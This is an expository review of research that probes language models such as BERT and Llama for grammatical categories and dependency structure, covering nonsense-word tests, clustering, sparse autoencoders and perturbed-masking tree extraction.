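UD's own rules may account for the rest. According to the guidelines in Universal Dependencies' *xcomp*, "them" in "We expect them to change their minds" is the object of "expect". This puts "them" two links from "change", by way of "expect", while the subject of a finite verb is one link from its verb. The guidelines' reasons, such as the form "them" instead of "they", also apply to "see him eat". If the treebank's annotators followed these rules, the probes learned to give pairs like "he ate" a shorter distance than pairs like "him eat" or "him to eat". Chen and Chin mention an analysis of this kind and reply that their design only requires the distance to stay constant across the three questions. However, they checked this with a parser that follows an older Stanford-style scheme, while the probes learned from a UD treebank.

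This explanation fails for the other word pair. Under the same rules, the path from "what" to the embedded subject has three links in the bare and infinitival questions and only two in the finite one, yet the probes found the greatest distance in the finite one. The models therefore seem to encode some distinction beyond UD distance. One simple possibility is that finite clauses are more self-contained than infinitival ones, so a word outside the clause is farther from the words within it. UD marks a related difference in its labels, but probes trained on distances don't use them. "Ate" in the finite question has the label for a clause with its own subject, and "eat" in the infinitival question has the label for a clause without one.

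The results are consistent with phase theory but do not favour it over this simpler account. A question like "What did she arrange for him to eat?" could help distinguish the two accounts. On a standard analysis, "for him to eat" is a full clause and so a phase, but it has no tense and its subject is "him". If "him" and "eat" were as close there as "he" and "ate" are in finite clauses, phases would explain the result better than tense. Testing the explanation based on UD's rules would require new probes, trained on a treebank that attaches "him" to "eat" throughout.

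### Grammar without meaning

A probe can also score well by using information that its annotation scheme does not record. In "The moose ate my pumpkin", a probe could link "ate" to "pumpkin" because pumpkins are food, without using the word's position to identify it as the object. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" shows that grammar and meaning can be separated, since it is grammatical but makes no sense.

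Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes on what they call Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. They took the test sentences of an English UD treebank and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that look like English. They kept the function words in place and gave each invented word the ending its position required, such as a plural -s, so the new sentences had the same trees as the originals.

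They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and then tested them on both the ordinary and nonsense versions. The probes were Hewitt and Manning's structural probe and the simple parser that Hall Maudslay and colleagues had compared with it. The parser's share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points on the nonsense sentences. With BERT, it still beat a probe on context-free word vectors by 20.4 points, so most of the advantage from context did not depend on familiar words.

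The structural probe lost more of its lead over its baseline, which was the most common tree for each sentence length, regardless of the words. BERT's lead in rank correlation shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 that comes from joining each word to the next. Such baselines do well partly because few undirected, unlabeled trees are possible. A five-word sentence has only 125, compared with just over a billion when direction and UD's relation labels are included.

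Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax. The drop may be due to a weakness of the probes, which had never seen nonsense words in training, and the researchers had too few invented words to train new probes. The test may also exaggerate the role of meaning. A familiar verb such as "devour" carries grammatical information, including that it needs an object. An invented verb carries almost none, so replacing one with the other removes some grammatical information along with the meaning.

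### Real words in the wrong company

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by using real words. It replaces each content word with another that appears elsewhere in the treebank in the same grammatical context. The new word must have the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same relations to the words that depend on it, so only a verb that can take an object can replace a verb that has one. Rules for each language then correct details, such as changing "an" to "a" before a consonant.

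The researchers built such treebanks for five languages and asked trained annotators to judge samples in three of them. The annotators rated 73% of the German sentences, 78% of the English and 87% of the French as grammatical. For an earlier method that ignored grammatical relations, the figures were 10%, 36% and 0%. The samples were small, with only 30 French sentences.

Arps and colleagues then used a probe that produces directed trees with relation labels. They trained it on ordinary sentences, using vectors from multilingual BERT, which uses the context on both sides of a word, and mGPT, which uses only the words to the left. The table gives attachment scores on the original sentences and the points lost on the nonsense versions.

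| Language | BERT score | BERT loss | mGPT score | mGPT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

The losses are mostly much smaller than the 15.4 points in the Jabberwocky test. Some of the loss may come from sentences that the replacement made ungrammatical. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different probes and models, but it fits the suspicion that invented words remove more than meaning. The probes lost less on relation labels than on attachment. mGPT's greater losses make sense because its vector for a word cannot include information about a head that comes later.

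Diego-Simón and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They measured how predictable each word was in its context and found that this had little effect on whether a probe found the right links. The number of words between a head and its dependent mattered much more, as did the depth of the link in the tree. For very deep links, the trained probe did no better than distances between the model's unmodified vectors. Together with the results from the five languages, this suggests that probes mix syntax with word order at least as much as with meaning.

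Arps and colleagues acknowledge that, whatever role meaning plays, their probe learns from treebank labels and "does not necessarily decode the syntactic generalizations that the model has learnt".

### A pattern with a meaning of its own

The nonsense tests are based on the assumption that grammar and meaning are separate. Generative linguists generally accept this, but construction grammarians do not. They describe a language as a large stock of constructions, each pairing a form with a meaning, that range from word endings to sentence patterns. One example is "let alone", as in "she doesn't eat fish, let alone meat". Its effect on the sentence is hard to derive from general rules.

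Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, looked for the English comparative correlative, the pattern in "The more she practiced, the better she became". Each half has "the" and a comparative, and the whole pattern means that one thing changes along with another. Neither "the" introduces a noun, as the word usually does, but the automatic tagger the researchers used still labels both as determiners, like "the" in "the cat". A probe trained on such tags would be scored as correct for predicting the same label, and no tag covers the whole pattern.

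The researchers trained a linear probe to tell whether a sentence contained the construction, using the average of the sentence's word vectors as input. Their artificial examples came in pairs with the same words in different orders, such as "The harder the two cats fight" and "The harder two fight the cats". Only the first is an instance of the construction. From the third layer upwards, the probe could distinguish the two with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, but it might have done so just by checking whether the noun came before the verb. On more varied sentences from the web, it was still at least 80% accurate from the middle layers on, although differences in vocabulary helped somewhat.

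As with UD labels, this shows only that the construction is decodable. Weissweiler and colleagues also tested whether the models could use its meaning. The models were given a short text saying that "the stronger you are, the faster you are", with a matching statement about "weaker" and "slower", and that Terry was stronger than John. They then had to choose "faster" or "slower" to describe Terry. The four DeBERTa models were right about half the time, which is chance level. BERT-large was right in 37% of cases when the correct adjective came earlier in the text and in 67% when it came later, so it mostly repeated the more recent one. When the text was changed so that the other adjective was correct, the smallest DeBERTa model still gave the same answer in over 99% of cases.

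Weissweiler and colleagues conclude that the models recognize the construction's form but cannot use its meaning. This conclusion is slightly too strong for RoBERTa-large, which scored between 69% and 78% after one of their corrections for bias. The models also date from 2018 to 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. More recent work on constructions in BERT includes Liu and Wu's *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), which examines four basic sentence patterns.

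Construction grammar defines a construction as a form together with its meaning, so by that standard most of the models in the 2022 test had not learned the comparative correlative. A linguist who treats syntax as separate from meaning could conclude from the same probe scores that the models had learned the structure.

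## What word categories appear when the labels are withheld?

A researcher who tests a model for a construction or a UD tag has to name the category first. Researchers can also work in the opposite order, forming groups from the model's vectors and then comparing them with human categories. They have done this with probes that receive only yes-or-no labels, with clustering, and with sparse autoencoders, which break each vector into a few parts. A group found this way is a latent category, because the method never received its label.

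### A probe with only yes-or-no labels

Michael and colleagues modified the edge probe of Tenney and colleagues. The probe is ordinarily trained on labeled pairs of words, such as "Mary" as the subject of "pushed". In the modified method, called latent subclass learning, it is trained only on whether the treebank links two words. The probe has 32 unnamed classes for the linked pairs, and the researchers check afterwards which pairs ended up in the same class.

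An ordinary yes-or-no probe computes one score for each pair of words. This one computes a score for each of its N = 32 classes and combines them:

$$P(\text{linked} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{W_i x}\Big)$$

Here x is the vector for the pair, Wᵢ holds the weights for class i, and σ turns a score into a probability. If S is the sum of the exponentials, the formula equals S/(1 + S), so one high class score is enough for the answer "linked". With three classes and scores of 2, −1 and −1, S is about 8.1 and the probability is 89%. The first class contributes 91% of S, so the pair belongs to that class. The training objective depends only on the 89%, regardless of which class produced it.

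A probe trained this way can answer correctly while putting nearly everything in a few classes. In a trial on BERT-large, the dependency probe used the equivalent of 3.5 equally large classes. Michael and colleagues therefore added two penalties based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. One penalizes uneven use of the classes across a batch of examples, which encourages the probe to use many classes. The other penalizes uncertainty about the class of any single example. With both penalties, the probe used the equivalent of 15 classes, but its accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell from 94% to 86%.

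Michael and colleagues compared the classes with UD using a version of F1 designed for clusters. For each linked pair, precision is the share of its class that has the same UD label, and recall is the share of pairs with that label that are in its class. A probe trained on the UD labels scored 0.84 on BERT-large. The main experiment, which withheld the labels, scored 0.19. Putting every pair in a single class would score 0.11.

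A low F1 score can mean that the probe's classes mix words with different human labels or that they divide those labels more finely. If the probe split every UD label into five equal subclasses without mixing any labels, precision would be 1 and recall 0.2, for an F1 of 0.33. The table therefore gives precision and recall separately for BERT-large. The last two columns give the effective number of classes, which is the number of equally large classes that the actual classes are equivalent to.

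| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 | Latent classes | Classes in the human scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relations | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 11.2 | 22.9 |
| Types of phrase | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Named entities | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 9.7 |
| Semantic roles | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18.7 | 8.7 |

The dependency classes mixed many UD labels, but not at random. Determiners, adjectives and possessives, which come before the noun in English, tended to fall in the same class, as did relative clauses and other modifiers that follow the noun. Subjects and objects also tended to share a class. Position in the sentence probably explains much of this.

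For semantic roles, the latent classes were finer than PropBank's. Classes containing Arg0 were fairly pure (precision 0.52), but the probe spread Arg0 over many of them (recall 0.17). This makes sense because PropBank gives the same number to participants as different as a buyer and a seller, which FrameNet separates. The entropy term that rewards many classes may also have contributed to the split, but the probe produced far fewer classes for dependencies with the same term.

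The probes for named entities, such as people, places and dates, gave the clearest matches. With ELMo, one grouping matched the human category of persons with an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for BERT-large, which grouped people with countries and nationalities. BERT-large did better on dates, scoring 0.70 to ELMo's 0.38. Michael and colleagues suggest that persons may stand out less in BERT because it splits rare names into pieces. The human scheme for numbers separates "three" from "third", but both models' latent classes put small numbers, up to about seven, together with words like "third" and kept larger numbers apart.

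Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity but low power. A match with a human category is strong evidence that the category stands out in the vectors, since the probe was not given the category labels. The method can miss structure that is there, so a failure to match is only weak evidence that the structure is absent. The score of 0.19 therefore shows only that UD's relations did not emerge from this training, not that BERT lacks them.

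UD still influenced the experiment. The treebank determined which pairs counted as linked, so an SUD treebank would have given the probe different pairs. Michael and colleagues also ran trials to choose the strength of the entropy terms, and kept the settings that agreed best with the human labels. This should have favoured UD, which makes the low agreement more striking.

### Clustering BERT's vectors

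Clustering doesn't use even the yes-or-no labels. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied it to about 210,000 word occurrences from news text, using the 12-layer version of BERT. Their algorithm starts with every occurrence in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters, until 1,000 remain.

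Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They needed 174 different labels: 152 for meaning, 11 for spelling or similar surface properties, 10 for word forms, and only one for syntax.

Many of the clusters were narrower than any part-of-speech tag. The Penn Treebank has one tag for numbers such as 9.6, but BERT's vectors for decimal numbers formed separate clusters for percentages and sums of money. Words for land, sea and air animals also formed separate clusters. One cluster combined words for female relatives with "nanny", "maid" and "housekeeping", even when the sentence was about good housekeeping by welfare staff. Dalvi and colleagues describe this grouping as a bias from BERT's training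 data.

The single syntactic label is weaker evidence about BERT than it seems. Before clustering, Dalvi and colleagues removed words that occurred more than ten times. They also removed function words, so no cluster of determiners or prepositions could appear. Clustering also favours whatever varies most. In the earlier example of four word groups at the corners of a rectangle, forming two clusters would separate nouns from verbs but lose the distinction between singular and plural, even though a probe could recover that distinction perfectly.

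Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing schemes automatically, counting a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same label. Part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank matched 30% of the last layer's clusters. When the researchers merged these tags into nine broader ones, the figure rose to 50%. A cluster containing past, present and -ing forms of verbs, for example, matches "verb" but none of the six Penn tags for verb forms.

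### Seven models and a longer list of categories

*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) extended the automatic comparison to every layer of seven models. Its method, ConceptX, again forms 1,000 clusters per layer and applies the 90% rule. The share of clusters that matched at least one human category ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R, which was trained on many languages.

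These overall figures depend heavily on what counts as a human category. The list includes capitalization and letter sequences as well as grammar and meaning. The table gives the share of clusters that matched each kind of category, and a cluster can match several.

| Kind of category | Clusters matched, across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Letter sequences | up to 48% |
| Suffixes | 1% to 25% |
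| Capitalization | 7% to 11% |
| Penn part-of-speech tags | 13% to 26% |
| Tags for types of meaning | 7% to 16% |
| WordNet, a dictionary of related meanings | 11% to 21% |
| LIWC, word lists from psychology | 5% to 16% |
| CCG tags, which state what a word combines with | up to 14% |
| Chunk tags, which mark a word's place in a phrase | up to 7% |

XLM-R's high total comes largely from clusters of words that share letter sequences. Multilingual models split words into more and shorter pieces, and words that share a piece often cluster together in the early layers. A cluster of words containing "ace" counts as a match under this list, but few linguists would regard it as a category of English. In most models, clusters that matched parts of speech or syntax were most common in the middle and upper layers.

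The low figure for chunk tags shows how different clustering is from supervised probing. Sajjad and colleagues labeled their texts with BERT-based taggers, and the chunk tagger was 96.9% accurate. A tagger trained on the labels could therefore recover chunk tags from BERT, but very few clusters matched them. Sajjad and colleagues conclude that the models do not encode the syntactic hierarchy behind these tags. The result more directly shows that chunk tags do not describe the main groupings of word vectors. One chunk tag covers any word that begins a noun phrase, including "the", "old" and "Mary", so such words would be unlikely to form a cluster.

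The 90% rule and the number of clusters also affect the result. Small clusters match easily, since a cluster containing only "good" and "great" counts as a match for "adjective". Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard methods for choosing the number of clusters, but one gave no clear answer and the other gave ten, so they chose 1,000 by judgment. The trends across layers were similar with 600 clusters. Broader part-of-speech tags made a much bigger difference, raising the share of matches for BERT from 13% to 42%.

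The 13%, an average over layers, is also less than half the 30% that Dalvi and colleagues found for BERT's last layer. The two groups also selected words differently, since Sajjad and colleagues dropped words that occurred fewer than ten times. An exact percentage of "matched" clusters therefore means little outside a particular setup. In both studies, broad word classes fit the clusters better than fine ones, and many of the remaining clusters combined grammar with meaning. One cluster contained countries and the related adjectives, and another contained different forms of verbs with similar meanings.

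### Several features in one vector

Clustering puts each occurrence of a word in exactly one group, although "dogs" is at once a noun, a plural and a word for an animal. A better description might treat the word's vector as a sum of separate features. These features are hard to find because each number in the vector usually doesn't stand for just one of them. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a unit in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

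A common explanation is superposition, which *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes as several overlapping features compressed into the same unit. A model can store more features than its vectors have dimensions if few of the features are active at once. Three features can share two dimensions, for example, if they point in directions 120 degrees apart:

- dates: (1, 0)
- Korean text: (−0.5, 0.87)
- computer code: (−0.5, −0.87)

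The first number changes with all three features, so it has no single meaning. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of zero can still pick out dates, since its output is 1 for a date and −0.5 for Korean text or code. The arrangement works because all three features are rarely active equally, which would cancel them out to a zero vector.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to recover such directions without labels. In one common design, it converts the model's vector h into a much longer list z, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

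$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(Wh + c), \qquad \hat{h} = b + Dz$$

W, c, b and D are learned numbers. TopK keeps the k largest entries of the list and sets the rest to zero, so the network represents each vector with a small number of features, often a few dozen. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes the squared difference between the rebuilt vector and the original. Other designs replace TopK with a penalty on the number or size of active features. After training, researchers look at the words on which each feature is active and try to say what those words have in common.

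### Parts of speech among the features

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, compared such features with the 17 UD tags. They used an existing autoencoder that turns 4,096-number vectors from Meta's Llama-3-8B into lists of 131,072 numbers. For each tag, they trained a probe on the features and ranked the features by how strongly they supported the tag. They then counted how many of the top-ranked features they needed for 95% of the words with that tag to activate at least one.

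No tag corresponded to a single feature. The 17 tags together required 498 features, 12% of which were used for more than one tag. A classifier that used only these 498 features tagged 87% of words correctly, compared with 24% for one that used 498 other features chosen at random and 92% for a probe on the model's unmodified vectors. A tiny part of the feature list therefore contains most of the information about parts of speech.

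The features were much less specific to their tags than this suggests. Bondielli and colleagues measured how exclusively each group was active on words with its own tag. The average score was 0.27, where 1 means active only on those words and 0.06 is chance. Adjective features were often active on nouns, and verb features were often active on nouns with the same form, such as "drink". Subordinating conjunction features were often active on prepositions, partly because words like "after" and "since" can be either. The Penn Treebank has one tag for both classes, so a researcher using Penn labels would have counted this overlap as agreement.

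Determiners and other closed classes needed fewer features than nouns and verbs. Bondielli and colleagues warn against inferring from this that the model has a neater category of determiners. A class with only a handful of words can be covered by a feature for each word, with no feature for the class itself. They tested only one model, one autoencoder and one layer near the output, and did not establish whether the model uses these features.

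### A plural without a singular

UD marks English nouns as singular or plural, as if the two were equal alternatives. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found an asymmetry between them in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They looked for features that separated singular from plural nouns and affected the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". In three of their four sets of test sentences, every such noun feature was active on plurals and inactive or weak on singulars. The word vectors of two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern with one exception.

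Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that these models mark the plural and leave the singular unmarked as the default. Linguists call this kind of contrast privative. It resembles English spelling, where "dogs" adds an ending to "dog". However, the autoencoder may exaggerate the asymmetry, because it has to describe each vector with few features and can use one fewer by leaving the more common value unmarked.

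Pythia's word vectors also had several plural features, which differed by meaning. One was strongest for words for people, including "men", "women" and "children", and another for words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks". A third was strongest for words connected with art, learning and religion, such as "poems", "scholars" and "monks". No standard grammar of English divides the plural this way. The two larger models had fewer features for grammatical number, and in each of them one feature dominated in all the tests.

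Some features also apply across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and on Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. In each language, they listed the 32 features that most influenced a probe for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

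This is evidence against Haspelmath's point only if the shared features amount to a shared category, which the experiment does not establish. The probes learned from UD labels, which apply one set of terms to all the languages. Features also overlapped between properties. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6% of their features, which Brinkmann and colleagues attribute to words such as French *il* that express both.

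### How much comes from the autoencoder?

The three plural features in Pythia might reflect how the model groups nouns, or how the autoencoder divided up a single plural direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes feature splitting, in which an autoencoder distributes one concept over several features, and absorption, in which a specialized feature takes over part of a general one. For instance, a feature for "children" might include plurality, so that the general plural feature stays inactive on that word. An inactive feature therefore does not show that the information is missing.

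The design of the autoencoder affects which features appear. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. An autoencoder that kept 20 features active per input recovered 98.4% of the known features, while one that kept 50 active recovered 23.4%. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compares several designs on a model of an artificial language whose grammar defines its parts of speech. The best features of one design matched the parts of speech perfectly. Two designs that are more common scored lower, and their best settings varied by part of speech.

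In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each feature has a learned timescale. The long-lasting features selected for inspection respond to passages on a consistent subject, while short-lived ones respond to local strings, syntax and repeated templates. A researcher looking for grammatical categories would do better to search the short-lived features, but this division exists partly because the tool has timescales built in.

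Readable features alone also don't show that a model has learned anything. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a comparison in which autoencoders received similar interpretability scores in several settings whether the models they were trained on had random or trained weights. Words have regular patterns of use in any text, and even an untrained network preserves some of them. Autoencoder studies therefore need an untrained baseline as much as probing studies do.

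### Does naming a feature bring human categories back?

Researchers can reintroduce human categories before anyone names a feature, by choosing which features to examine. Bondielli and colleagues and Brinkmann and colleagues selected features with probes trained on UD labels, so a feature unrelated to any UD label was unlikely to be selected, however important it was to the model. Solinsky and Pakhomov began by assuming that Pythia had features for grammatical number. *LinguaLens*, by Jing, Yao and colleagues, offers a broader framework for studying linguistic mechanisms with autoencoders. According to *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), its early version covered six areas from phonetics to pragmatics and tested features on pairs of sentences that differed in one chosen property. Such pairs work well for finding a distinction researchers already know about, but researchers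 cannot use them to discover new ones.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares autoencoder features with pairings of a word and its grammatical position, such as "see" as the verb. Autoencoders trained without labels matched these pairings less well than autoencoders trained to match them. The supervised autoencoders help test whether vectors can be broken down into such pairings, but only the unsupervised ones test whether the pairings emerge without labels.

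The table summarizes where human decisions enter each method.

| Method | Before the groups form | After the groups form |
|---|---|---|
| Latent subclass learning | Which pairs of words count as linked, and how strongly to encourage many classes | Comparison with human labels |
| Clustering | Which words to include, and how many clusters to form | Names from annotators, or a matching rule and a list of categories |
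| Sparse autoencoder | How many features to allow, and how many can be active at once | Selection with probes or sentence pairs, and a description of each feature |

Naming a feature after training assumes less than training on labels, because the feature exists first and the name can turn out to be wrong. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov call their feature for art, learning and religion a plural feature, but the words on which it is strongest include "Davies" and "Richards", which are usually surnames. Both end in -s, so the feature may partly follow spelling. Spelling can't explain their feature for people, which is strong on "men" and "children".

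Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend treating a description as a hypothesis about when the feature will be active, and testing it on new examples, including difficult ones. A feature for plurals should be active on "geese" and inactive on "lens", while a feature for words ending in -s should do the reverse. A researcher can test "plural noun for a person" against "plural noun" in the same way, without deciding in advance which category belongs in a grammar.

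The annotation by Dalvi and colleagues was not a strict test of this kind, because their annotators could create a new label whenever no existing one fitted. They ended up with 174 labels for 243 meaningful clusters. The 87% therefore measures how often people can find some description for a cluster. On the same layer, a fixed list of part-of-speech tags matched only 30%. A useful control would have been to mix in groups of words from an untrained model and count how many the annotators called meaningful.

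Brinkmann and colleagues think language models probably use different concepts from people, which would make human descriptions of features biased and sometimes poor at predicting when a feature is active. Dalvi and colleagues similarly allow that BERT may relate words in ways people cannot understand. The 36 clusters that their annotators did not find meaningful could reflect such relations or just noise. Nobody has a description of these clusters to test on new words, so that method can't show which they are.

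## What sentence structure appears without a treebank?

Clustering and sparse autoencoders group words, but they don't show how a model connects the words of a sentence. To study those connections, researchers have extracted trees from language models without training a probe on a treebank. One prominent method, perturbed masking (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), measures how much BERT's prediction of a hidden word depends on each of the other words. The resulting trees differ so much from UD that Buder-Gröndahl questions whether human grammar is the right analogy for BERT. Some of the differences probably come from the method, however.

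### Hiding two words

BERT's developers trained it to guess words that they had replaced with a placeholder. BERT's vector at the position of a hidden word therefore contains information about what the missing word might be. Perturbed masking uses this in five steps:

1. Hide one word and record BERT's vector at its position.
2. Hide a second word as well and record the vector at the first position again.
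3. Measure the distance between the two vectors, which is the second word's impact on the first.
4. Repeat this for every pair of words, in both orders, and enter the impacts in a matrix.
5. Find the tree in which heads have the largest total impact on their dependents.

For a sentence x, the impact of word j on word i is

$$f(x_i, x_j) = \big\lVert H(x \setminus \{x_i\})_i - H(x \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i \big\rVert$$

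where H(...)ᵢ is the vector at position i and the backslash means "with these words hidden".

If "old" is hidden in the sentence "Mary read old letters", BERT receives "Mary read ___ letters". Hiding "letters" too removes a clue about the first gap, which changes BERT's vector there. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Word whose vector moves | Hide "Mary" | Hide "read" | Hide "old" | Hide "letters" |
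|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | – | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| read | 4 | – | 2 | 7 |
| old | 1 | 3 | – | 5 |
| letters | 1 | 6 | 4 | – |

The matrix does not directly identify the root, so Wu and colleagues took it from the treebank, here "read", when they scored their trees. The tree with the highest total, 17, attaches "Mary" and "letters" to "read" and "old" to "letters", which matches the UD tree. Picking the largest number in each row would not always produce a tree. For example, if hiding "old" moved the vector for "letters" by 7, this method would make the two words each other's heads, with no link to "read". The algorithm therefore compares whole trees, excluding any with crossing links.

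Changing one number can change the tree. If hiding "read" moved the vector for "old" by 6 instead of 3, "old" would attach to "read" in the best tree, even though "old" describes the letters.

### Scores and sentiment

On 1,000 English sentences with UD annotation, the trees from BERT had an attachment score of 41.7, and trees extracted the same way from a BERT with random weights scored 10.2. A chain in which each word depends on the next scored 35.0. BERT's training clearly matters, but the chain does nearly as well without any model. When Wu and colleagues ignored the direction of the links, BERT's lead over the chain grew from 6.7 points to 12.2, so some of the mismatches were disagreements about which of two linked words was the head. In "It closed on Sunday", the method made "on" the head of "Sunday", while in UD "Sunday" is the head of "on".

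Wu and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned its own syntax, and they tested whether that syntax was useful for classifying opinions. The sentence "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great" expresses a negative opinion of the fajitas and a positive one of the salads. An existing network for classifying such opinions gives more weight to words that are close to "fajitas" or "salads" in a dependency tree. Wu and colleagues supplied this network with different trees and averaged its accuracy over five runs.

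| Source of distances | Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trees from a standard parser | 76.08% | 80.98% |
| Trees from BERT | 75.99% | 81.21% |
| Simple chains | 74.39% | 80.82% |
| Word positions, without a tree | 75.23% | 81.12% |

The trees from BERT did about as well as the parser's trees, but this is weak evidence about their grammar. Chains were within two points of the best result on both sets of reviews, and on the restaurant reviews even plain word positions beat the parser. Wu and colleagues had also biased the BERT trees toward short links.

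### Trees that networks choose for themselves

Earlier research on latent tree learning showed that a tree can be useful without resembling any known grammar. In this approach, a network builds a tree for each sentence and uses it to combine the word vectors into a sentence vector. Training rewards only success at a task, so the network can learn to build whatever trees help.

In *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) trained two such models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The better model scored 69.5% on a varied test set, slightly above the 68.1% of a comparable model trained to produce parser-style trees. But the better model's trees agreed with the Penn Treebank no better than random trees did, with an average F1 of 19.0 for its trees and 21.3 for the random ones.

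The better model joined the first two words of a sentence 77% of the time, compared with about half for random trees, and usually joined a negation to the next word. It also produced units such as "discussed the", which fail the usual tests for phrases. When Williams and colleagues retrained it from different random starting points, the average F1 between trees from different runs was only 49.9. The other model was much more consistent, but only because it nearly always joined words one after another from the left. Neither result suggests that the networks had learned a better grammar of English.

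Unlike BERT, these networks had to build trees, so their results do not carry over to it directly. The consistency check would still be useful for perturbed masking. If several copies of BERT trained from different starting weights produced the same departures from UD, those departures would be less likely to be an accident of training.

### Where the trees depart from UD

Buder-Gröndahl repeated the dependency experiment on the same 1,000 sentences, leaving out seven because of a problem with word numbering. Of the 21,047 remaining words and punctuation marks, 58% had a different head in the trees from BERT than in UD. For 35% of these, the head in the BERT tree was the root of the sentence, usually the main verb. Buder-Gröndahl counts the root as its own head, and by that count the root was the head of about 42% of words in the trees from BERT and 30% in UD.

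The trees were much closer to UD in main clauses than in embedded ones. Subjects of the root had a different head than in UD in 24% of cases, compared with 92% for subjects of complement clauses, such as "he ate" in "she thinks he ate". For objects, the figures were 15% and 73%. About two thirds of the mismatched subjects in complement clauses were attached to the root, but only 37% of those in relative clauses were. A tendency to attach words to the main verb therefore explains many of the errors in embedded clauses, but far from all.

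Two of Buder-Gröndahl's examples show why another annotation scheme would help only in part.

| Example | Word | Head in UD | Head in the tree from BERT | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| browse at the morning market | market | browse | at | at |
| projects include extending the district | district | extending | include | extending |

SUD would remove the first difference but not the second. No mainstream theory makes "district" the object of "include" in this sentence. Similarly, the tree for "this will put new limits on" attaches "new" to "put", while all major theories connect the adjective with "limits".

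Buder-Gröndahl also considers a theory in which "a" is the head of "a time". That could explain why "a" depends on "was" in the tree for "there was a time". But under that theory "time" should depend on "a", and in the tree it also depends on "was".

Even for prepositions, the trees from BERT match SUD only partially, although Buder-Gröndahl describes the direction of the links between prepositions and nouns as systematically flipped. Of the roughly 600 nouns that UD attaches to the root in the way it attaches "market" to "browse", only 97 had a preposition as their head in the trees from BERT, and over half kept their UD head.

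### Is human grammar the wrong analogy?

Buder-Gröndahl's conclusion depends on impact being a good measure of which word is the head, which is open to doubt. Buder-Gröndahl plausibly suggests that the main verb has a large impact because it provides grammatical and semantic clues about many other words, but a word can provide such clues without being the head. Perturbed masking could therefore attach "district" to "include" even if BERT also represented "district" as the object of "extending".

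Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, also hid one word and then two, but measured the change in the probability of the correct word instead of the movement of a vector. On English news text, their trees from BERT recovered 46% of the treebank's links, ignoring direction, while joining neighbouring words recovered 49%. As a control, they applied the measure to a small model that had been partly trained to reconstruct treebank trees. It scored 45%, compared with 44% for an ordinary network trained on the same text. A low score on this kind of measure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks treebank-like structure. The control is not an exact test of Wu and colleagues' method, because their vector distances gave better trees than their own probability-based version.

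The tree-building algorithm may add to the attraction of the root. It has to give every word except the root a head, even when all the impacts are weak. A link to the root can never close a loop, so the algorithm can still use one in some cases where it has to reject a link to another word. Running the same analysis on an untrained BERT would show how much of the attraction comes from the algorithm, but Buder-Gröndahl does not report such a test.

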